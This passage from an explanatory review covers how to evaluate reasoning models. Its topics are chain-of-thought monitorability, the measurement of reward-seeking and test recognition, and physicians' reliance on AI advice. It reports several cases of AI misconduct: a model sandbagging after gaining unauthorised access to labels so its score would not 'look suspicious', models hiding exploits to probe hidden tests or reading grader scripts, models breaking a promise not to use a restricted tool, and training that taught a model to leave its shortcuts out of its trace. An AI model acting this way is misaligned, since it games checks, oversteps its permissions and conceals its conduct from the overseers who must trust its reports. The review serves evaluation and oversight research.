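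A reasoning trace can be informative without helping the monitor that reads it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had models look for security flaws in code. When they suppressed an internal signal linked to the written step of identifying a vulnerability, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random signals. This is modest evidence that the written step was connected to the answer. Three OpenAI models then graded the analyses, given the code, the trace, the model's answer and the reference answer. They gave the right grade 42% of the time, and would have scored 53% by marking every analysis correct. Across analyses from three models, they marked only 4 of the 34 wrong ones as wrong.

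In one of these cases, the model claimed that hidden null characters, which mark the end of a string in C, would make a program copy more text than it had room for. The functions that copy the text stop at the same null character as the function that measures it, so the flaw didn't exist. The jury approved the analysis unanimously, though an expert with the same material rejected it. The jury had the information it needed but couldn't follow the argument. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) also warns against assuming that a monitor can use a trace just because the model needs it.

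The opposite mistake is to credit the trace with a success that didn't depend on it. In a second experiment by Li and colleagues, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after a hint that appealed to authority, but a simple rule that used only the final answers did equally well. Anyone who reports that trace monitoring works should also run the same monitor without the trace, as the sabotage tests did.

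### How much a model can do without writing

If only hard tasks force a model to write down its steps, an evaluator needs to know how hard a task must be. Researchers measure this with a time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time) for answers given without written reasoning. *Think Fast*, a June 2026 paper, estimated this horizon at 3.0 minutes for GPT-5.5, with an interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Its median forecast was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

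GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. *Think Fast* tested it on 37 of its task sets with instructions to answer immediately, and confirmed that it used no hidden reasoning tokens. It matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37, and its average score across all of them was 19.5 percentage points higher. It scored 77% on competition mathematics, up from GPT-5.5's 39%, and 92% on one set of abstract visual puzzles, up from 28%.

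The improvement is clear, but it is hard to convert into a time horizon because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets. The tests had too few long tasks for the fitted curve to fall to 50%. The curve fitted to the 31 sets with short answers was nearly flat and gave a horizon of 150 minutes, which the team considered implausible. When they added ten hypothetical sets of tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, the estimate dropped to 19 minutes.

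They also varied the number and length of the hypothetical tasks. The table gives the median estimate from repeated fits to resampled data, which comes out higher than a single fit:

| Task sets in the calculation | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Real sets only | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| Plus 1 hypothetical set, at 4 hours | 1.2 hours | 10 minutes to 219 hours |
| Plus 3, at 4, 8 and 16 hours | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |
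| Plus 10, from 2 to 96 hours | 23 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |

When the curve is nearly flat, a small change in success rate greatly changes the time horizon. With the slope fitted to the real tasks, raising Astra's success rate at a given task length from 50% to 62% would multiply the horizon by about six. With the ten hypothetical sets added, the same increase would multiply it by about 2.5.

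One commenter on the post objected that the data didn't support the assumed failures, since the fitted curve had predicted something else. The team replied that a curve fitted mostly to tasks the model has mastered isn't informative either, and that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, such as sudoku (31%). Astra would probably fail a task lasting days if it couldn't write anything down. But the data don't determine whether to add three sets of assumed failures or ten, and that choice changes the estimate by a factor of about two. The team concludes that the horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

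Two other ways of analysing the same results give lower figures. Leaving out the sets on which Astra's scores didn't vary lowers the estimate to 9.2 minutes. Among the 16 sets that each yield a usable horizon, the median is only 2 to 3 minutes, about the same as GPT-5.5's overall figure. Both methods probably understate Astra's progress, because they discard sets it has mastered, where much of that progress lies. The 80% horizon changes much less, from about 1 minute without the hypothetical tasks to 1.5 minutes with them. But the 50% figure is the more cautious guide to how far to rely on traces, because a model that can do something unseen half the time can already cause trouble.

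AISI's measurements on mathematics alone agree with the team's range. The post gives AISI's September estimate for Astra as 30 minutes. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports that by December Astra was solving problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most 6 minutes for the earlier models AISI had tested. Estimates based on how long people take to solve mathematics problems may not apply to other kinds of thinking.

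Readers of the post disagreed about what such horizons mean for safety. One argued that a person needs only a few minutes to form a bad intention and choose a harmless-looking first action. Another replied that even an hour is far too little thought to plan something ambitious under good monitoring, but was worried by the trend. Both could be right, since a long scheme may still show up in the written steps even if a short bad judgement can be missing from them.

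### How training changes the trace

*Astra is hard to monitor* attributes part of the change to recurrent depth, a design in which the model passes its internal state through some of the same layers more than once before producing a token. Astra uses only a little of this, and OpenAI believes the harm to monitoring has been minimal so far. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that a base model that predicts text better can also do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what its trace contains. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they improve.

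Google has described a case in which training changed the trace directly, because a penalty for reward hacking in the model's solutions was accidentally applied to its written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over a small training run that was not part of any released model, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related wording in the traces, fell by 61%, while features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

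Taken together, the figures are worse than any one of them alone. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell from 89 to 80. Someone counting suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In a comparable run after Google had removed the grader's access to the reasoning, the amount of hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, though the evidence comes from a single pair of small runs. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An evaluator should ask a developer whether any part of training rewarded or penalised the content of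 reasoning traces, even by accident.

Training can also make traces more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for traces that carried more information about their outputs, without using a monitor or labels of good and bad behaviour. Monitoring improved for all three models whose traces the researchers had deliberately degraded. For models with ordinary traces, unsafe responses became easier to predict. Nobody has yet shown that this works on the largest models.

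The most recent measurements mostly show that leading models are becoming harder to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over their traces. Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra had more control than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in its trace. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported for AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected. But an older model isn't always easier to monitor. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released before the test of control existed, scored higher on it than any current model.

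Incriminating content in a model's reasoning may drop because the model misbehaves less or because it writes less about its misbehaviour. OpenAI also found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, and counts this as an improvement in alignment. That may well be right, but OpenAI's internal monitoring covers reasoning as well as actions. If the same kind of monitor raised these flags, less revealing traces could account for part of the difference. To separate the two causes, an evaluator has to find misbehaviour from the actions alone and then check how often it appears in the trace, as Google did.

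### Clean traces and suspicious ones

How far a clean trace should reassure an evaluator depends on how often the model misbehaves without mentioning it. Let *c* be the share of runs in which the model cheats and *s* the share of those runs in which the trace gives no sign of it. If the monitor notices every sign and raises no false alarms, then

$$P(\text{cheating}\mid\text{clean trace})=\frac{cs}{cs+(1-c)}$$

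Suppose that a model cheats in 10% of runs. At the start of Google's run, *s* was 11.2%, so a clean trace would lower the probability of cheating from 10% to 1.2%. By the end, *s* was 36.4%, and a clean trace would lower the probability only to 3.9%. Real monitors miss some signs of cheating, so the actual probabilities would be higher. Evaluators also have to measure *s* on the model they are testing, because it can triple during training, as it did in Google's run.

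The strength of a clean reasoning trace as evidence against bad reasoning depends more on how long the bad reasoning would be than on how long the task is. A model may take hours to work out a six-month recovery plan, and its trace may faithfully record all the arithmetic. But the model could favour the loan because the treasurer seemed to want it, and that takes so little reasoning that a clean trace is only weak evidence it didn't happen. The trace is better evidence that the model didn't carry out an elaborate calculation unrelated to the plan, because it would probably have needed to write that down.

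Evaluators also need to know whether they are reading the trace itself or a summary of it. Li and colleagues warn that a summary can drop hesitations and self-corrections or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. A clean summary is therefore weaker evidence than a clean trace.

A suspicious trace is a reason to investigate. If a model cheats in 10% of runs and mentions it in 88.8% of those, and 5% of honest runs also look suspicious, about two-thirds of the suspicious traces come from runs in which it cheated. If it cheats in one run in 1,000, with the other rates unchanged, fewer than 2% do. The model may also have dropped the suspicious idea a few lines later, as it did with the false steps that researchers planted, and many of the safe answers in the refusal tests followed unsafe reasoning. The evaluator should read to the end of the trace and then check what the model did.

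A monitor has to compare the steps in a model's reasoning with the actual rules of the task, not just look for guilty language. When AISI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview about tasks on which they had cheated, the models often described the action as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. A reasoning trace could contain the same mistake and show the forbidden step without any wording that marks it as forbidden.

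An evaluator who suspects a particular influence can test for it by removing it, whatever the trace contains. For the charity, the evaluator could ask the question perhaps 20 times with the sentence in which the treasurer sounds keen to borrow and 20 times without it. If the model recommends the loan 18 times with the sentence and 8 times without, the treasurer's wording is affecting the advice, even if all 40 traces discuss only interest rates.

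## Checking that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

There are two reasons to expect a reasoning model to answer the treasurer differently from how it answered the evaluator in forty runs of the charity's question. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for passing automatic checks, so it may have learned to pass checks rather than do the task they were meant to measure. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

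### Satisfying the checker

Recent models still reward hack, meaning that they score well in ways the task's designers did not intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for its task, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The score alone would have looked good and believable. In another case, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol hiding exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run in the same scaffold.

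Reward hacking describes a model's behaviour, while reward-seeking describes its motive, and either can occur without the other. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could hard-code the expected answers to its unit tests. If it holds back because it thinks a grader would probably catch this, it is reward-seeking but not reward hacking. If it hard-codes the answers because it expects to be rewarded for doing so, it is doing both. A well-known program that learned to spin a boat in circles to collect points was reward hacking without any concept of reward.

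The model that holds back is the hardest of these to evaluate because it passes the tests. Its good behaviour depends on a grader, and there may be no grader when a customer uses the model.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what users want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI made the model believe that the grader rewards something other than what users want. They did this by training the model further on invented documents, such as news articles, textbooks and company memos, rather than by stating the disagreement in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or treat it as a test.

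The first experiments used points of programming style with no right answer. One was whether to build a list with a single compact expression (a comprehension) or with a loop. The researchers trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader favours comprehensions and users favour loops, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Each copy read about 20 million tokens. The documents described only what each party preferred, never how AI models behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then did the same coding tasks. With *G* for the grader, *D* for the opposing party, *f* for the feature and *R* for how often the feature appears, the measure is

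$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour.

The documents describe an opposing party because, in earlier trials, they described one party at a time and models tended to infer that everybody else wanted the same thing. A model that wrote comprehensions after reading about the grader might therefore have been trying to please the user.

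The researchers checked the method on models whose leanings they already knew. They trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to flatter the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps favoured the party each copy had been trained to flatter. A version of the same model that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards had an average gap of 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. A second reward-hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, showed a much smaller effect, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned the behaviour less strongly.

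They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour generally widened during the run. The gaps between other pairs, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

A further test put honesty at stake. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

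| Stage of training | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Switching from the second set of documents to the first multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by about 68 later. In both sets, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The 9% therefore doesn't show that the late model was honest, because it stopped being honest when it believed the grader didn't reward honesty.

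The steady gaps between other parties make it unlikely that o3 just became more deferential to everyone. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that later versions learned the documents more thoroughly. In that case, a model that already favoured the grader would show a growing gap in the grader's favour, while the gaps between parties it treated alike would stay the same. The versions tested also lacked the safety training of a released product, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

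An outside attempt to repeat this measurement on another model did not find the effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tested Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. This was a course project on one model, and Olmo 3 probably went through much less of this training than o3, so both results could be right. Still, an evaluator can't assume that every reasoning model has become a reward-seeker, and has to measure the model in question. That usually takes the developer's help, because it requires retraining the model.

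### How a strategy spreads during training

The calculation that updates a model after each batch of attempts gives some idea of when a strategy will spread. Under the method DeepSeek used for R1, every attempt pushes the model towards itself in proportion to its advantage over the other attempts at the same question. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) turns this into an equation for a whole behaviour:

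$$\Delta\theta=\kappa\eta\cdot\pi\cdot\bar A$$

Here Δθ is the weight the behaviour gains per batch (on a logarithmic scale), π is the share of attempts that show it, Ā is the average advantage of those attempts, and κη is a constant of the training recipe. With the same average advantage, a behaviour found in 30% of attempts gains thirty times as much per batch as one found in 1%. A rare behaviour therefore spreads slowly at first and faster once it is common.

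Beam's developers report that the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helped to predict its behaviour afterwards, although the frequency of a behaviour could change dramatically during training. Their predictions improved when they combined a behaviour's starting frequency with its advantage under the reward. The starting frequency can be hard for an evaluator to measure, because a behaviour that appears in 1% of attempts has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 tests. That behaviour could still be common by the end of training.

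Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and checks it on several training pipelines. The aim is to find the pressures that spread misaligned traits so that developers can deal with the cause.

Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, proposes that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training covers more kinds of task, and uses a toy model to show how this could happen. In the toy model, each attempt either involves reasoning about the grader or doesn't. Skill at each approach improves separately with use, and training favours whichever earns more reward. With only one environment, a habit specific to it can easily win, because the model may learn it quickly and has no use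 for anything more general. With more environments, each such habit helps in only a few of them, while considering what the grader will look for is useful in all of them. In the simulations, enough variety made reward-seeking dominant even when it was very rare at first.

That result assumes that thinking about the grader improves performance on average, and that this skill carries over between tasks at least as well as local habits do. The post also assumes that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help a model that is thinking about its grader, which it acknowledges is unrealistic. One reader objected that the model leaves out the downsides of reward-seeking, since if reward-seeking only works on top of ordinary skill, training might do better to improve the skill. The reader also pointed out that arithmetic works nearly everywhere and isn't reward-seeking, so varied tasks should favour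 honest general skills too.

When a model learns a narrow trick, developers usually add training tasks on which the trick fails. This may not reduce reward-seeking, because a model that correctly anticipates what each new grader will reward will score well on the new tasks too.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, which could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed before release. According to OpenAI, evaluation awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests, and o3 and newer models reasoned more about being evaluated over the course of reinforcement learning.

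Measured rates of grader awareness depend heavily on where researchers look. Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts from evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking. Anthropic used a monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use. Both also concern awareness of a grader, which overlaps with awareness of a test but is distinct from it, because a model can think about how a monitor will judge its response to a real request.

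A model may recognise a test without behaving differently, just as a driver who notices a speed camera may already have been keeping to the limit. It takes an experiment to find out what the model would have done if it had not noticed the test.

Anthropic used probes on Claude Fable 5 and found that it internally represented environments differently according to how easy they were to exploit. This difference grew over training, as did reasoning about graders that the model did not write out. Researchers then weakened the model's representation of the grader by steering, which means altering a model's internal activity as it runs. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was affecting what it did. But steering can also disturb other things, which may account for some of the lost reward.

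An evaluator without access to a model's internals can check whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour by varying the signs that it is a test. Suppose the evaluator runs 200 cases with obvious signs, such as a placeholder name and an empty inbox, and the same 200 with those signs removed. Two failures in the first set and 14 in the second would be unlikely to be due to chance. Eight failures in the first and nine in the second would support the view that recognition makes no difference, at least for these cases. Comparing runs in which the model happens to mention a test with runs in which it doesn't is much less informative, because the model tends to mention a test in odd, artificial cases, which may also be easier or harder to get right.

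Some models act on recognising that they are being tested. In one transcript published by Højmark and colleagues, a model chose what users preferred, reasoning that graders would reward this. In another, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between grader and user as a test and submitted the code that users would prefer. These transcripts show that a model can pass a test for reward-seeking because it is seeking reward, but the researchers picked them by hand, so they don't show how often this happens.

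### What 300 clean tests can establish

Suppose an evaluator runs 300 independent tests of the charity's model and finds no harmful recommendation. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests would be $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 tests, the upper bound on the rate of harmful recommendations is about 1%. If the model recognised 180 of the tests, and would behave well in any test it recognises, those 180 results give no evidence about its behaviour in real use. Only 120 informative tests remain, and the bound rises to 2.5%. For a service that gives 10,000 recommendations a month, the evidence would then be compatible with up to 250 harmful ones instead of 100.

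Discarding all 180 is the most pessimistic choice. If recognition reduces the failure rate without removing it, the recognised tests still count for something:

| Failure rate in recognised tests, compared with the others | Upper bound on the rate in use |
|---|---|
| The same | 1.0% |
| Half | 1.4% |
| A quarter | 1.8% |
| Zero | 2.5% |

The experiment with and without signs of a test can show which row is closest. Without that experiment, an evaluator who wants to claim 1% needs 300 tests that the model doesn't recognise. If the model recognises 60% of the tests it is given, the evaluator has to run 750.

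The count of 180 is uncertain because such counts usually come from reading traces, and a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. If it silently recognised another 60, only 60 informative tests would be left and the bound would be 4.9%. The formula also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the requests the model will get, which a more accurate count cannot ensure. If the 120 unrecognised tests are mostly routine questions about late invoices, they give little evidence of how the model behaves when asked about loans.

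A failure is evidence about behaviour in use even when the model recognised the test. If a model recommends a ruinous loan in what it has identified as a test, there is little reason to expect better advice from it in use.

### Remedies and their limits

The obvious remedy is to make tests look like real work. Many tests put a moral dilemma in a few tidy sentences, which real users seldom do. For the charity, the evaluator could supply a folder of forty invoices, some irrelevant emails and a grant letter with the end date in its third paragraph, and ask only for help with this month's payments. The test is whether the model notices that the grant is about to end. To check the realism, the evaluator can mix such cases with real requests and ask a language model to tell them apart. If it does much better than chance, the model under test probably can too. Even if it doesn't, the model under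 test may pick up on cues that it missed. Some giveaways are also hard to remove, because no responsible evaluator will let an agent move real money to see whether it pays the wrong account.

Tests built from real usage avoid most of the invented detail that makes a test look artificial. An evaluator can take requests that users have agreed to share, remove the personal information and give them to the new model. This works well for single questions. With an agent, it fails as soon as the new model takes a step that the original model didn't, because the recorded replies from the bank or the email system no longer fit. Software then has to invent the rest, which makes the test look artificial again. A sample of ordinary requests will also contain few of the rare cases where a mistake would be severe, so the evaluator has to add them.

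Reading trajectories can show that an agent succeeded by the wrong means, as when agents found the official fix in a project's history, but it will not catch every case. In one set of transcripts, o3 reasoned about graders in up to 32% but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so at least 7% contained such an action without any reasoning about graders. Training can widen this gap between reasoning and actions, as Google's accidental penalty did. A reader should look at what the agent opened, changed and sent before reading its explanation.

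Hidden checks of the outcome don't depend on the model's explanation. For the charity's agent, the evaluator would compare the bank ledger with the list of payments due and ignore the agent's own report. The agent must not be able to access these checks. Versions of o3 often searched for the grading script and read it, in up to a third of samples on some evaluations. One found a file called grader.py in its working folder and added irrelevant code because the file checked for it. GPT-5.6 Sol gained access to hidden tests through the results of its own submissions. The check should therefore run on a different machine after the agent has finished, and send nothing back to it. Advice is harder to check this way because the outcome of a loan, for example, may not be known for a year.

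The most direct remedy is to compare test results with deployment data. Suppose the tests found a failure rate of 1%, but reviewers then find 50 failures in a random sample of 2,000 real conversations, a rate of 2.5%. Either the tests were too easy in some way or the model behaved better in them. The evaluator can look for the cause by rerunning the 50 failed conversations as tests. If the model now gets them right, there is a serious possibility that it recognises when it is being tested, though ordinary variation between runs could also explain some of the change. Because real users have to encounter the failures first, this remedy suits a small trial with reversible decisions better than a hospital ward.

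Deployment data may also have this problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026) counts a monitor in deployment as a kind of grader. A reward-seeking model might behave better for customers whose conversations it expects somebody to review. The sample of deployment data should therefore include settings with little visible oversight.

All these comparisons also apply only to the model version tested. In *Apollo Update May 2026*, Apollo Research made evaluations its second priority, behind studying how training produces misbehaviour, because evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". A deployer faces a smaller version of this problem whenever the supplier replaces the model. The Beam results suggest that one more round of reinforcement learning is enough to make old test results unreliable.

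## Testing the person and the model together

Even tests that predicted a model's behaviour perfectly would leave out the person who acts on its advice. In the charity example, the same model's errors cost four times as much when the treasurer caught fewer of them. An evaluator has to watch people use the model to measure how many of its errors they actually catch.

### Overreliance and underreliance

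Overreliance is the share of wrong advice that a person follows, and underreliance is the share of right advice that a person rejects. Both describe behaviour, so a questionnaire about trust can't measure either rate. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish overreliance from trust, which is a state of mind, and point out that people may follow advice to save time or effort as well as because they trust it.

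Overall accuracy can hide both rates. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice on borrowing in 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. Two treasurers then decide the same 100 cases with its help:

| | Treasurer A | Treasurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed (out of 20) | 15 | 5 |
| Right advice rejected (out of 80) | 4 | 14 |
| Overreliance | 75% | 25% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 17.5% |
| Right decisions | 81 | 81 |

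Each treasurer makes 19 mistakes, but A's cost more if following wrong advice means a loan that the charity can't repay (100 units) and rejecting right advice means a late fee (1 unit). A's mistakes then cost 1,504 units and B's cost 514.

Someone who follows wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. To account for this, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions before and after seeing an answer and its sources from Llama 4 Scout, a text generator. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. In the 171 decisions where the physician was wrong at first and the model was right, physicians failed to correct their answer 36% of the time. In the 48 where the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, physicians gave up their right answer 35%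 of the time.

Physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported the model's wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when they thought none did. They were also more than twice as likely to accept correct advice when they thought a source supported it, so it is unclear whether removing the sources would help. The experiment did not vary the support at random, so wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been more plausible in other ways.

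### Trials with physicians

Most trials report an overall score, which shows whether a model helps on average but not how people respond to its mistakes. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025) describes a trial of 92 physicians, half of whom could use the AI model GPT-4 as well as their usual references. All of them had an hour for five cases based on real patients, and had to decide what to do as new facts arrived. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and the others 35.7%. After adjustment, the difference was 6.5 points. The GPT-4 group also spent about two minutes longer on each case. Longer answers tended to score higher, and adjusting for answer length cut the difference to 3.7 points.

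GPT-4 scored 43.7% on its own, so there is no sign that the physicians improved on it, though the comparison has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The marking scheme gave points for good decisions but deducted none for bad ones, so a physician who copied a harmful suggestion along with a useful one lost nothing. In a separate rating, 7.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those without it had potential for severe harm. o1-preview later scored far higher on these cases, but physicians using it would approach its score only if they took its advice.

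Researchers can measure how a model's mistakes affect the people using it by putting errors in its advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Half could consult correct advice from the language model GPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors in the advice on three of the six cases. The group with correct advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

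That figure is an average over all six cases. If the whole loss came from the three flawed ones, it was about 28 points in each. Participants could choose whether to consult the model, and according to NEJM Clinician only about 70% did, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was larger still. But the trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. Part of the gap may exist because correct advice helped the first group.

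*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial of a remedy. All 72 physicians were trained in AI and had optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of the six cases. Half also received a nudge, a change in presentation meant to influence a choice without restricting it. These physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, and each piece of advice came with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light, based on the average judgement of three models from different families. The group with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher than the group without it (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

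The light is a second opinion from other models, and its value depends on whether they detect the error. They may detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, since models can share misconceptions. The nudge also had two parts, and the trial can't show which worked. A hospital that wanted to copy it should test the lights on mistakes its own model has made, and check that a mistaken red light doesn't discourage physicians from following good advice.

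Evidence from newer models points to the opposite problem. In April 2026 Wu and colleagues had 101 American generalist physicians each write plans for six cases from the team's medical benchmark. Each physician did two cases with ordinary references, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but the physicians still scored below the leading models working alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. They sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did no better.

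Wu and colleagues also calculated how the physicians would have scored if they had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans. These combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' or GPT-5.4's own plans, even with the model's bad recommendations included. On these cases, then, underreliance lowered scores more than overreliance did. However, the marking favours complete plans, and a physician may leave out a routine follow-up because it seems too obvious to write down.

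Of the models in these physician trials, only GPT-5.4 was clearly a reasoning model. ChatGPT-5.1 could answer with or without lengthy reasoning. Wu and colleagues did not compare GPT-5.4 with a text generator, so their trial can't show whether reasoning improved the physicians' decisions. The trials with planted errors are also of little help here, because a researcher rather than a model wrote the errors.

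### Does it help to see the reasoning?

Physicians seem to like visible reasoning. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians ranked three outputs by how much they would rely on them. The full output of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, came first in 48.9% of 315 rankings, a condensed version in 32.1% and GPT-4o's output in 19.0%. But people don't always prefer the format that helps them most. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) found that 50 participants preferred reasoning laid out as a plan or a set of subproblems but were better at finding errors in a plain sequence of steps.

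The most careful experiment on how a model's reasoning affects people's decisions is in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025). In it, 752 people acted as hiring managers for 40 rounds, with advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the model both saw a candidate's ratings for education and experience. In the last 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which stood for what an interviewer learns by meeting someone. The researchers told participants that the model couldn't see this rating. Personality fit had a weight of 1.5 in the formula that set the right answers, compared with 1.2 for experience and 1 for education.

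Participants decided once before seeing the advice and again afterwards, and were paid for each correct decision. They got no feedback between rounds. One group saw only the words "AI is thinking" and then the recommendation. Another also saw one line of reasoning, and the last group saw three that all led to the same recommendation.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
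| Agreement with the model, rounds 1–20 | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the model, rounds 21–40 | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Everyone relied less on the model once they had information it lacked. But people who saw reasoning relied on it more than the others, agreeing with it in almost one more decision out of every 20, and they gained less from their extra information. The length of the reasoning made no clear difference to how often people agreed with the model. Making people commit to a decision first didn't prevent the effect, and neither did telling them exactly what the model was missing.

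The loss of 2 to 3 points is modest, and may partly reflect a higher starting point. Seeing the reasoning made participants slightly more accurate in the first 20 rounds, when following the model was usually sensible, so they had less to gain later. The participants were also not professional recruiters, and they saw a tidied version of Gemini's reasoning. Still, the situation in the experiment is common in decision support. The charity's treasurer may know that a donor is about to withdraw, and a fluent argument based on last year's accounts could make that knowledge seem less important than it is.

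Other experiments found that explanations can help a great deal. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with visual puzzles and one with logic questions from the American law school admission test. In the first, 27 people chose the missing panel in a pattern, then saw the model's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer. After the explanation, it stayed about the same, at 48.8%, but their confidence rose.

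The second experiment divided 100 people among five conditions. Showing people the model's answer more than doubled their accuracy, but adding an explanation, a heatmap or probabilities made no significant difference. People who read the model's written explanations followed 84.2% of its right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. People who saw probabilities for each option instead corrected 37.5%, though that difference could be due to chance.

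The logic questions gave a different result. This experiment had 80 participants, 20 in each condition. The advice came from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six questions out of ten.

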